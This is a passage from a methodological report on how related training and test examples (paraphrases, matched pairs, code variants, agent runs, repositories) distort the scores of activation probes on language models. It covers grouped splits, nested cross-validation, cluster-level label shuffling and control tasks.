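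The simple model may explain why a small category would be affected most. When positives are rare, the direction w depends mainly on the average of the positive training rows, and the push from one relative becomes z = ρ·√(d/n₊), where n₊ is the number of positive training rows. With ρ = 0.5, d = 200 and 16 positives, as in the category of relations, the probe would recognise 96% of test tokens that have a relative in training, even if the category had no direction of its own. With 186 positives, the average over all categories, it would recognise about 70%.

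The gap between the two splits also changed during the language model's training. After 256 and 512 steps, it was at most 0.005 in the typical category, and it appeared only later. Perhaps the vectors for "dog" and "Dog" were not yet similar at those early steps, which would make ρ small, but He and colleagues did not test this.

The study's main conclusion, about when the categories emerge, held under the stricter split. With that split, 34 of the 35 categories became decodable within the first 1,000 steps, down from all 35, and the median category still became decodable at step 256. A leak that appears only late in training can change the final score without changing when a category first becomes decodable.

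### Scores close to the maximum

Some comparisons find almost no difference, partly because the scores have nowhere to go. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests whether probes can detect a wrong intermediate answer planted in a chain of arithmetic. It compares ordinary cross-validation with folds that keep every version of a problem together:

| Model | Ordinary folds | Grouped by problem | Change in AUROC |
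|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.995 | 0.996 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.995 | 0.992 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.998 | +0.001 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard mode | 0.991 | 0.994 | +0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode | 0.991 | 0.994 | +0.003 |

The changes are no larger than the standard deviation across the grouped folds, which was 0.003 to 0.006. The last two rows come from the same weights and have identical scores, so they hardly count as separate tests.

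The label pattern would keep the leak small even if the scores were lower. Each problem supplied one clean context and two corrupted ones. A corrupted row therefore shares its problem with one row that has the same label and one that has the opposite label, and their effects roughly cancel. A clean row shares its problem only with rows that have the opposite label, so any leak should lower the ordinary score slightly. Four of the five changes are in that direction, but they are too small to confirm it.

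This comparison supports a claim about new problems of the same kinds. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of problems, because all 500 problems were generated from 12 templates, or about 42 per template on average. Grouping by problem leaves other problems from the same template in the training set, although the paper describes its folds as free of shared templates.

In a second test, the probes were trained on four types of planted error and tested on the fifth. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every held-out type. Memorised error patterns are therefore an unlikely explanation for the high scores, but the test problems still used templates seen in training.

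*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* trains one copy of each of five language models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, then uses probes to identify which copy produced an activation. The best AUROC was 1.000 for four models and 0.9997 for the fifth. Keeping both answers to a question in the same fold lowered AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.0192 at most.

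Grouping lowered the score slightly, though under the simple model it should have raised it. Each question has one answer from each copy, with opposite labels, so separating the two answers should have lowered the ordinary score. With such a strong signal, the difference may come from the make-up of the folds.

A control experiment in the same paper shows how a real leak can have little effect. Two more copies of each model were trained on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe was tested on telling them apart. Its near-perfect scores led to the discovery of identical activations in different folds. The duplicates probably arose because averaging over short or formulaic answers gave the same vector more than once.

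After the duplicates were grouped, the AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer on. The split had leaked, but this result doesn't show that the leak caused the high score. Even training on unrelated data had changed each copy's activations in a way the probe could still detect. The control's score had seemed too high because its designer expected the control to contain no signal.

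Rewording the questions had a far larger effect. The paper took a direction learned from the original questions and tested it on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, made by swapping words, changing sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Keeping both answers to a question in the same split had tested the direction only on new questions in the original style.

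The paraphrase result is harder to interpret because the original computing environment had been lost, so the copies in this experiment may have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiment. If the direction came from the original copies, a probe that relied on features specific to them would fail on new copies even without any rewording.

### Two thousand variants of one prompt

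Changing a single letter in a coding prompt produces a version even closer to the original than a paraphrase. For each token in a prompt, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made six variants by changing one letter, six by changing three letters, and six by replacing the whole token with a similar one. Average prompt lengths ranged from 100 to 146 tokens, so 18 variants per token gives about 1,800 to 2,600 variants of a typical prompt.

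Sternfeld and colleagues' probes use the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes any code, to predict whether the code will work and be secure. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, programming language and type of weakness. Since the benchmark appears to supply one prompt for each language and weakness, all the rows for a probe are variants of one prompt. They held out a random 20% of the variants, balanced by label, and don't describe grouping them by the position of the altered token.

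The average AUROC was about 0.70, with 0.753 for weaknesses in how code handles outside input and 0.674 for unsafe settings, such as a weak encryption method. These scores estimate how well a probe classifies new variants of prompts in its training data, not how well it would flag new programming tasks, which a developer would usually want from a warning system.

Each probe has only one prompt, so grouping by prompt would leave nothing to train on. An intermediate test could hold out whole token positions. For an average test row, about 14 of the 17 other alterations at the same position are in the training set. At some positions nearly all 18 alterations change the outcome, so training rows from the same position mostly share the test row's label and could raise the score. At most positions only a few alterations change the outcome, so the labels are mixed.

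The gap between the two groups of weaknesses could partly reflect this pattern. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines the code's structure before it starts writing and individual settings later. They may be right, but the same gap could appear if alterations that affect input handling were concentrated at fewer positions. Testing a claim about new tasks would require training one probe on many prompts and holding out whole prompts.

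### Comparing the results

The studies use different measures, so the sizes of their score changes are only roughly comparable. In the table, "copies" means differently trained versions of the same language model.

| Study and task | Cluster | Labels within a cluster | Split by row | Relatives together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin: preferred reply, from the difference | A pair and its mirror image | Opposite, with reversed vectors | 84.5% accuracy | 61.5%, on a larger sample |
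| Kirin: preferred reply, one at a time | Two replies to one conversation | Opposite | 21.75% accuracy | 54.9%, on a larger sample |
| Yen: false answer in a passage, layer 8 | Two versions of one example | Opposite | 24.4% accuracy | 56% |
| He and colleagues: word category, Pythia-160M | Forms of one word | Nearly always the same | 0.874 balanced accuracy | 0.841 |
| *The Knowing-Saying Gap*: planted error | Versions of one problem | One clean, two corrupted | 0.991–0.997 AUROC | 0.992–0.998 |
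| *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*: copies trained on right or wrong answers | Two answers to one question | Opposite | Near 1.0 AUROC | Lower by at most 0.0192 |
| The same paper: copies trained on unrelated data | Duplicate activations | Not reported | Near 1.0 AUROC | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sternfeld and colleagues: security of future code | Variants of one prompt | Mixed | About 0.70 AUROC | No grouped score |

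The simple model predicts the direction of all the large changes. Relatives with the same label raised the score for word categories, and relatives with the opposite label lowered it for single replies and for passages with false answers. The relational probe's score rose despite opposite labels because the vectors were reversed too. The model is also consistent with the small changes in the planted-error study, where the labels partly cancel and the signal is strong. The results for Hai and Li's bias probes, whose labels are balanced within each context, also fit the model.

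It does less well on the question-grouped comparison of fine-tuned copies, where the small change was in the opposite direction from the one it predicts. It also can't predict the size of a change without estimates of ρ and the effective dimension, which none of these studies reports in a form that fits the formula.

The sample is also skewed. Kirin and Yen found the largest changes when they corrected their own work, and researchers tend to recheck odd results, such as accuracies below 25%. They are less likely to recheck when a leak raises a score from 65% to 75%, because that looks like success. The table therefore shows that large effects happen, but not how common they are.

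Splitting Kirin's 40,000 pairs once by row and once by pair, with increasingly large training sets, would directly test the predicted size of the push. For mirrored rows, the model predicts a push of roughly √(d/n), so it should be about six times weaker with 32,000 training examples than with 800. If the row-level score stayed near 84.5% on the full dataset, the model would be missing something important about how these probes memorise their training rows.

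## How far scores move in code and agent data

A row of code or agent data belongs to several nested clusters, whereas a paraphrase usually belongs to only one, its question. How far a score moves therefore depends on the level at which the researcher groups the rows. Few studies have compared levels, and the clearest comparison for agent runs doesn't use activations.

### What rows share at each level

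An AI coding agent gets a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and works on a repository (the files of one software project). At each step it writes some text and usually runs a command, whose output goes into its transcript. A probe can use the activation at any token the agent writes. In vulnerability data, a row usually summarises one function. Functions changed in the same security fix belong to one commit, a recorded change to a repository.

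| Data | Level | What its rows have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | Step | One piece of writing and the whole transcript before it |
| Agent runs | Trajectory | A transcript that grows with every step, and the same edits |
| Agent runs | Task | The task text, the starting code and the tests |
| Agent runs | Repository | Coding style, file layout and names |
| Agent runs | Benchmark | Prompt format and the way its makers chose the tasks |
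| Vulnerable code | Function | Nearly all the text of its vulnerable and fixed versions |
| Vulnerable code | Commit | One fix, often with one cause and one type of weakness |
| Vulnerable code | Repository | Coding style, helper functions and programmers |

In the earlier algebra, the cluster vector c becomes a sum with one part for each level:

c = c_trajectory + c_task + c_repository + c_benchmark.

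After a split by task, no training row comes from the same trajectory or task as a test row, but many can still come from the same repository. This overlap raises the score only if rows from the same repository tend to have the same label. A claim about new repositories therefore needs a split by repository.

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* treats each task as a cluster, identified by its suite name and task identifier together, presumably because an identifier such as "user_task_11" is unique only within a suite. All three language models use the same fold assignments. The four suites, which include banking and travel, each appear in both the training and test data, so the design suits a claim about new tasks in familiar suites.

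Rows can also be related because one was edited from another. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 28,568 programs that coordinate several language models. The programs came from 1,701 automated searches, in which each new program is an edited version of an earlier one, so the researchers put all the programs from a search in the same split. But they ran several searches on each puzzle, and the same puzzles appear to occur in both the training and test sets. Their results, which come from features of the program text rather than activations, therefore support claims about new searches better than claims about new puzzles.

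### Copied code and shared fixes

Programmers often copy code within and between projects, and researchers have long worried about how this affects evaluations. In 2019, Miltiadis Allamanis published a paper on how duplicated code harms machine-learning models of code. Wiryadi cites it and the paper that introduced the PrimeVul dataset to support the point that duplication and leakage inflate results.

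PrimeVul pairs each vulnerable C or C++ function with a harmless version of the same function. A classifier that recognises only the function or the project gives both versions the same label, so it can't get both right. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) reports that GPT-4 labelled both versions correctly in only 12.9% of pairs, even when it reasoned before answering. Guessing at random for each function would give 25%. PrimeVul also splits its data by date, so the test code is newer than the training code.

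Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, re-split PrimeVul by repository, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. They kept only one function from each fix, because functions from the same commit share a root cause, a type of weakness and surrounding code. After they also removed functions that their analysis tool could not process, 1,122 functions from 275 repositories remained.

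A small change to the algebra shows how functions from one fix can leak even when the dataset contains both versions of each. Let u be the effect of this particular fix on the activation, for example because it adds the same length check to three functions. With y = +1 for the vulnerable version and −1 for the fixed one, each row is

x = y·(s + u) + c + e.

Suppose the training set contains both versions of one function, and the test set contains another function from the same commit. The vector c cancels in the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, but the training pair adds 2(s + u). If u is unrelated to s, the push towards the right label for the test row grows by 2|u|²/n. Pairing doesn't remove this leak because u changes sign along with the label, much as it does in Kirin's reversed differences.

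The repository split already prevents this leak, though, because a commit belongs to one repository and all its functions end up in the same part of the data. The benefit of keeping one function per commit is that a fix with many functions no longer counts many times in the score. Grouping by commit would also have stopped the leak, without discarding any functions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect of either step, and their detector is a fine-tuned language model that searches the code, not a probe. When they tested it on functions from 217 other repositories in a separate collection, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.0%. Neither test set shared a repository with the training data, so new repositories were apparently easier when they came from the same dataset as the training data.

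### From new commits to new projects

Lbath and Amini tested an activation probe with cross-validation folds grouped by commit and by project. A language model reads each function along with a description of its project's security risks, warnings from an analysis tool and some related code. The probe combines activations from four layers at the function's tokens into a risk score. When all functions from a commit stayed in the same fold, accuracy was 66.2% with the language model GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with 50% for guessing. When whole projects stayed together, cross-validated accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points.

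That loss is small, considering that prompts from the same project share a coding style and often the same description of the project's risks. But the dataset contains equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless versions, so recognising the project doesn't help the probe predict the label. The loss could come from fixes that programmers use repeatedly within a project, or from less familiar code. The drop could be much larger in a dataset where some projects have mostly vulnerable functions.

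Testing on newer code changed accuracy more than testing on different projects did. On PrimeVul's newer test functions, accuracy with GLM-5.3-Flash was 60.0%, about 6 points below the commit-grouped score. Lbath and Amini attribute this drop to the code being newer, but the test set may also contain more unfamiliar projects, so the two effects could overlap.

Wiryadi grouped the data by repository throughout and trained probes on Python functions with four types of weakness, such as code that lets an attacker alter a database query. On 152 functions from other repositories in the same collection, the probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 across five language models.

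Wiryadi then applied the probes, without retraining, to 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by a change to one function. The probes scored the vulnerable version above its fix in 61% to 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing two versions of the same function should be easier than the comparisons behind AUROC, because whatever the versions share affects both scores equally. The lower figures therefore suggest a real drop in performance, but the weakness types and the data source both changed, so the cause is unclear.

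Wiryadi reports no row-level score. Splitting up the matched pairs might even have made it lower than the grouped one.

### Twenty-two million activations from coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) asked whether an agent's activations contain information about the state of the program it is editing. Two language models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, attempted each task up to ten times on two benchmarks of real programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks). This produced 22,714 trajectories with a median of 52 steps and two edits. They saved the activations at every fifth token the agents wrote, which gave 22.4 million vectors for each layer they studied.

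After each edit, they checked whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether a test that had passed at the start now failed. They labeled each vector with the results from the latest edit. They trained logistic regressions at five layers and split the data so that all attempts at a task stayed together.

The table gives the AUROC at the best layer. The number before each arrow is for a probe tested on new tasks from the benchmark it was trained on, and the number after it is for a probe tested on the same benchmark but trained on the other one.

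| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.571 → 0.553 | 0.779 → 0.532 | 0.587 → 0.531 | 0.737 → 0.564 |
| Passes the tests | 0.727 → 0.669 | 0.732 → 0.645 | 0.828 → 0.781 | 0.832 → 0.767 |
| Fewer failing tests | 0.708 → 0.615 | 0.722 → 0.648 | 0.808 → 0.771 | 0.841 → 0.776 |
| Breaks a passing test | 0.678 → 0.620 | 0.745 → 0.626 | 0.721 → 0.667 | 0.792 → 0.750 |

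Silva and colleagues don't give a score for a random split of vectors, but such a score would have been hard to interpret. Laguna's 7.5 million vectors on SWE-bench Verified come from 4,991 runs. With 80% of the vectors in training, an average test vector would have about 1,200 training vectors from its own run and 12,000 from its task. The label could change only at one of the 14,545 edits, so nearby vectors would nearly always have the same label.

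For a difference-of-means probe with clusters this large, the earlier formula simplifies to

z ≈ √(ρ·d/K),

where K is the number of clusters. Suppose that a task's share ρ is 0.5, the effective dimension d is 200, and all vectors from a task have the same label. With 500 tasks, z is 0.45, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 with no concept signal at all. That is slightly above the 0.727 that the real probe reached on new tasks. Labels do vary within a task, which would weaken the leak, but the example shows why the split by task was necessary.

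Even after that split, a probe can score well above chance by detecting only whether the agent has edited anything. Before the first edit, the agent can't have reduced the number of failing tests or broken any, and the task is still unsolved, so all vectors from this period are negative for three of the four properties. If 40% of vectors come before the first edit and half of the others are positive, such a probe would have an AUROC of 0.79.

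The 40% figure is invented, but the transcript shows whether the agent has made an edit, so the activations could easily contain that information. Testing on another benchmark wouldn't expose the shortcut, because every run starts without edits. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, but that test can miss this shortcut just as it can miss leakage. Two better checks would be to score only the vectors after the first edit, and to compare the probe with a classifier given only the step number and the number of edits so far.

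The same issue affects the paper's most surprising claim, that future edits can be predicted from the activations. Silva's group also trained probes to predict the program's properties a given number of steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUROC for predicting whether the current program passes the tests was about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, and to 0.52 and 0.60 at 50.

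The median run has two edits, so the program often stays the same for many steps. A probe that detects only the current state would therefore predict the near future better than chance. At 50 steps ahead, the remaining signal might reflect only the difficulty of the task. To distinguish planning from these explanations, a researcher could test only on moments followed by an edit that changes the label, and compare different moments within the same task.

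### What a split by task leaves open

Tasks from one repository share a test setup as well as a coding style. The agent may find one project's tests easy to run and another's nearly impossible, so its success rate can differ between projects. A probe that detects the repository can use that difference to predict success on new tasks from the same repositories.

Suppose one repository supplies 230 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, or 46%. A random 80/20 split by task puts about 184 of them in training and 46 in the test set. If the agent succeeds on 70% of this repository's tasks and 50% of the rest, a probe that detects only the repository has an AUROC of 0.60 on the test set, even though no task appears in both sets. If the success rates were equal, its AUROC would be 0.50.

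Real collections can have many tasks per repository. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, studied 499 attempts to find the files relevant to a reported problem, from 12 repositories. They found that the uncertainty in how an attempt would continue depended mainly on the task, not on the individual step, which supports treating all steps of a task as one cluster. Their forecast of success before the agent started had an AUROC of 0.481 on repositories left out of training. They used repeated runs rather than activations, and without a matching score for repositories seen in training, the result doesn't show how much the change of repository affected the forecast.

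The transfer results in Silva and colleagues' study are more informative. If the two benchmarks have no repositories in common, a probe trained on one and tested on the other can't benefit from a familiar repository. For the two properties that measure progress on the tests, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.09. The change of benchmark may explain part of the drop, so familiar repositories probably raised these scores only modestly.

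A probe on Laguna that predicts whether code parses or compiles had an AUROC of 0.779 on SWE-bench Pro, but this fell to 0.532 when the training data came from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers attribute the drop to different failure rates, since over 92% of the labels on Verified are positive, while those on Pro are nearly balanced. But Pro also contains several programming languages, and a probe on Laguna's first layer already reached 0.760 there. The probe may therefore have relied on surface features that identify a language or repository in which the check often fails. Holding out repositories, and then whole languages, would test this.

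### Run-level and task-grouped folds

The largest measured effect of grouping in agent data comes from Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, who predicted whether an agent's run would fail. The baseline was a logistic regression on four counts, the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then added four features of the run's structure, such as the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. The gain is the increase in AUROC from these extra features. Zhao measured it with folds that split runs at random and again with folds that kept all runs of a task together:

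| Collection of runs | Runs | Tasks | Gain, random folds | Gain, grouped by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 600 | 35 | +0.085 | −0.011 |
| tau-bench | 660 | 165 | +0.046 | +0.028 |
| Web navigation | 600 | 203 | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| OpenHands | 600 | 574 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| SWE-Gym | 376 | 376 | +0.142 | No test possible |

For SWE-agent, the gain disappeared. Its 600 runs include only 60 successes, all from five of the 35 tasks, so every run on the other 30 tasks failed. With 17 runs per task on average, random folds put about 13 other runs of the same task in training for each test run. The extra features could then help the classifier recognise the task, even if they didn't help it predict outcomes on a new one.

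The grouped result is also uncertain, because only five tasks had any successful runs. When Zhao added more flexible functions of run length to the baseline, the grouped AUROC was below 0.45 both with and without the structural features. The original gain of 0.085 therefore does not support a claim about new tasks, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that run structure is useless for them.

On tau-bench, about 60% of the gain remained. The dataset has only four runs per task, one from each of four language models, and a larger number of tasks, both of which should weaken the leak. Even the original gain was uncertain, with a 95% interval of −0.005 to +0.100 when Zhao resampled tasks. Because the same four models appear in both training and test data, grouping by task can't separate the gain from the identity of the model, and Zhao did not separate them in another way.

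SWE-Gym has one run per task, so random folds already hold out whole tasks. Zhao wanted to group the runs by repository, but only two of the 11 repositories contained any failures. Three of the five test folds would then have had only successes, leaving AUROC undefined. In such data, a classifier can identify many successes by recognising the repository, and grouping can't show how much this raises the score. The SWE-Gym gain fell to −0.006 when Zhao let the baseline use the logarithm and reciprocal of run length, so task structure may have added little.

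Clusters can also extend beyond a single benchmark. Zhao trained on five collections and tested on the sixth, comparing the real dependencies with artificial ones. The artificial ones kept the number of earlier steps each step relied on but changed which steps those were. The real dependencies had their largest lead on SWE-Gym when other coding collections were in the training data. When Zhao removed all coding data from training, the artificial dependencies did better. Holding out only SWE-Gym had left similar coding data in the training set.

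These results show that a classifier with only eight inputs can appear to improve for reasons that don't carry over to new tasks. A probe should be able to recognise a task more easily, because an activation has thousands of numbers and contains information about the task text itself. The results don't measure how much a probe's score would fall, because the classifier's inputs describe the structure of a run and the gains are differences between two scores.

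### Comparisons still missing for activation probes

None of the code and agent studies discussed here compares a random split of functions with a split by commit for the same activation probe. None compares a random split of steps or runs with a split by task, or a split by task with one by repository. So far, the effect of these choices on probes can therefore only be inferred from the algebra, from other kinds of clusters and from classifiers that don't use activations.

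Silva and colleagues' data would suit the agent comparisons. The trajectories are public, the language models are open, and task names such as "sympy-14531" identify the repository. A researcher could fix a set of test vectors and train four probes on equal numbers of other vectors, each probe using a different source: the same runs as the test vectors, other runs of the same tasks, other tasks in the same repositories, or other repositories. The differences between the four scores would show how much each level of relationship adds to the score.

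The test repositories would need both successful and failed runs, which SWE-Gym shows is not guaranteed. All four probes should also leave out the vectors from before the first edit. Otherwise, they could all score high by detecting how far the run has progressed, which would make the effect of related training data hard to see.

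## Choosing layers, testing significance and giving intervals with related examples

Treating related rows as independent can make a study's results misleading even if every source stays on one side of the final split. This can happen before the final test, when the researcher usually compares layers, token positions and penalties, or afterwards, when the researcher calculates a p-value or an interval.

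### Nested grouped cross-validation

If a researcher tries 28 layers and reports the best test score, they have used the test rows to choose the layer, so the score is too high. Nested cross-validation makes such choices using only the training data. It selects settings on the inner folds before measuring performance on the outer folds, and both sets of folds must use the same grouping key.

In the earlier example of 100 questions in six wordings, with 28 layers, two token positions and four penalty strengths, there are 224 settings to choose from.

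1. Divide the questions into five outer folds and set one aside (20 questions, 120 rows).
2. Divide the other 80 questions into four inner folds of 20, again keeping each question's wordings together.
3. For each setting, fit the scaler, the principal components and the probe on three inner folds. Score the fourth, and rotate until every inner fold has had its turn.
4. Keep the setting with the best average inner score, and use the inner test scores for that setting to choose the threshold.
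5. Refit everything on all 80 questions with that setting, then score the outer fold once.
6. Repeat for the other four outer folds.

Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as K_o(K_i·L + 1), where K_o and K_i are the numbers of outer and inner folds and L is the number of settings. With five outer folds, four inner folds and 224 settings, that is 5 × (4 × 224 + 1), or 4,485 fits, which is practical for linear probes. The five outer folds may select different layers, in which case the final score describes the whole procedure rather than any single layer.

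Fixing a choice in advance takes less work. Li and colleagues always probed the layer 70% of the way through the model and used the inner folds, grouped by prompt, only to choose the penalty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin studied whether activations predict a correct answer and had the probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Kirin chose that length without looking at any labels, because it was the longest opening for which at least 75% of training responses had not yet stated an answer.

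Leaks between stages can be hard to see. In one of Kirin's later analyses, a second classifier took the probe's score as one of its inputs. Suppose fold 1 is the test fold. The second classifier trains on probe scores for folds 2 to 5, but the score for a row in fold 2 comes from a probe trained on all the other folds, including fold 1. The test fold's labels have therefore influenced the second classifier's training data, even though no question is in two folds. Kirin acknowledges this leak, which probably did little harm because the probe's score added nothing measurable in that analysis. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using only data from each outer training set to produce the training scores for their second stage.

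### How a leaky inner split picks the wrong layer

If the outer folds keep rows from the same question together but the inner folds split rows at random, the outer score is still a fair estimate of the resulting probe's performance. However, that probe may be worse than one chosen with inner folds that also keep questions together.

In the earlier algebra, a test row's score favours the correct label by an average of |s|² when its question is new, and by |s|² + mρ/n when m siblings with the same label are in the training set. When a concept signal is present, the standard deviation of the score is about √((|s|² + (1 + (m−1)ρ)/n)/d). The table compares two invented layers, with 400 questions, five training siblings for each test row, n = 2,000 and d = 200.

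| Layer | Squared length of s | Question's share ρ | Accuracy, inner folds by row | Accuracy, inner folds by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 78% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 74% | 70% |

The row-level inner folds select layer 10, where the question is easier to identify from the activations. That choice lowers accuracy on new questions by 10 points, and a paper that reported the concept as clearest at layer 10 would be wrong.

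Leakage also makes the threshold too low. At layer 10, negative rows with siblings in the training folds score further below zero than negative rows from new questions. If the researcher sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the leaky inner folds, the rate on new questions will be about 3.5%.

Matched pairs distort the choice in the other direction, because the leak lowers the scores of layers where the two members look alike. Yen's probe at layer 8 scored below chance under a row-level split, and Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split should not be used to choose a layer. That warning is sound, but the leak may not have changed Yen's own choice of layer 20, which also did well when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split.

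A layer chosen on an inner split without leakage may still work poorly on other data. With related examples kept in the same split, a probe at layer 20 was more accurate on the training task than one at layer 28. On claims where the model had either recalled the true year or copied a false one, the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28.

### Shuffling labels by row and by cluster

Many probing papers shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and check that it scores about 0.50. This check can reveal that test labels have entered the training procedure, but it can't detect leakage through related rows. Shuffling row by row breaks the agreement between related rows' labels, so the leak disappears from the control but remains in the real analysis.

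The researcher can keep labels consistent within each cluster by assigning one random label to all of its rows, then retrain the probe with the same row-level split. Because these labels have no connection with the concept, a probe that still beats chance is doing so by recognising clusters.

A tiny dataset shows the difference. It has four questions with three wordings each, and the researcher holds out one wording at a time. The probe has learned only which question each row belongs to, so it predicts the label of that question's other two wordings, or guesses if their labels differ.

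| Question | Real labels | Labels shuffled by row | One random label per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no |
| 2 | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes |
| 3 | no, no, no | no, no, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| 4 | no, no, no | no, yes, no | no, no, no |
| Expected score | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

In the middle column, question 1 happens to keep matching labels, so the probe gets all three of its examples right. For each of the other questions, it gets one right on average. When the example with the odd label is held out, the probe wrongly predicts the label its two siblings share. When either sibling is held out, the remaining two labels differ and the probe guesses. The total is 50%, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the split is safe. With one random label per question, the same probe scores 100%, but it could only guess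 if the researcher held out whole questions.

A real linear probe identifies clusters less reliably. With one random label per question and a row-level split, it would score 68% for 400 questions at d = 200, as calculated earlier. A single random labelling can give a high score by chance, especially with few clusters, so averaging over many labellings is better.

If siblings have different labels in the real data, the random labels should keep that pattern. For matched pairs, a coin toss can determine which member is positive, and a probe will then score below 50% on a leaky split. Giving both members the same label would test for a leak that the real data don't have.

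The result shows how large the leak is when there is no concept signal. Researchers can't simply subtract it from the real score, because a probe that already classifies a row correctly gains nothing from a related row in the training set. The test also covers only the key that defines the clusters, so assigning random labels to questions can't reveal an advantage from shared templates. To test for that advantage, the researcher would give each template one random label and keep the split by question.

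### Significance with clustered labels

Researchers can also use random labels to test whether a grouped score could be due to chance. They shuffle the labels many times, retrain after each shuffle and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. If this happens c times in K shuffles, the p-value is (1 + c)/(K + 1). When siblings share a label, the shuffle must move labels between whole clusters here too.

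Suppose a probe gets 56% on the 100 questions, each in six wordings, and always gives the same answer to all six wordings of a question. Shuffling by row treats the 600 answers as independent, so chance scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points and 56% looks clearly significant, at three standard deviations above 50%. Shuffling by question gives a standard deviation of 5 points, which puts 56% only 1.2 standard deviations above 50%, well within the range expected by chance.

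The number of label shuffles limits how small the p-value can be, which matters when a study tests many layers. Yen tested 21 layers and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 100 shuffled-label probes, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, or 0.21 after correction, so no layer could have reached significance. As an alternative, Yen also recorded the best score over all layers in each shuffle and compared the real best score with those. This accounts for the advantage of choosing from many layers.

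That test gave p = 0.0005, the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles. But when Yen compared the probe with random directions, only the last layer was significant after correction, and only for two of the three ways of drawing the directions. A small p-value from shuffled labels therefore doesn't rule out that a random direction would perform as well.

Even with a sound split, probes trained on shuffled labels can score above chance for no clear reason. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, keeping all data from each question on the same side of the split. With shuffled labels, the probes were right 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%, and Kirin found no explanation. Each control used only one shuffle, so it is hard to tell how unusual these scores are. Kirin compared each probe with its own control rather than with chance, which cut the weakest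 probe's apparent success by about half.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The idea of giving each cluster one random label predates the current concern with leakage. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to find out whether a probe reads grammar from a language model's activations or learns the grammar task by itself.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag, so if "dog" was assigned "verb", every occurrence of "dog" had that label. The activations can't encode these random tags as grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The highest score the probe can be expected to reach is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus whatever it gets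 right by chance on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

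The neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. The linear probe also memorised a great deal.

In this report's terms, each distinct word is a cluster, and the same word can appear in both the training and test sets, so the control accuracy is the result of the cluster-label test. Hewitt and Liang used it to choose between probes and did not change the split. Holding out whole words would have brought the control accuracy down to chance, as in the study of phrases such as "day to day".

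Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers resembles the invented example above. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe may score slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, not because the layer has better information about grammar.

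The control task must give each distinct word a single random label, but summaries sometimes omit this rule. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows it exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the control as random labels for "inputs". A reader who took that to mean a new label for every row would get control scores near chance, and even a probe that memorises words would look highly selective.

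### The dispute over control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to this one. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T. A probe gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

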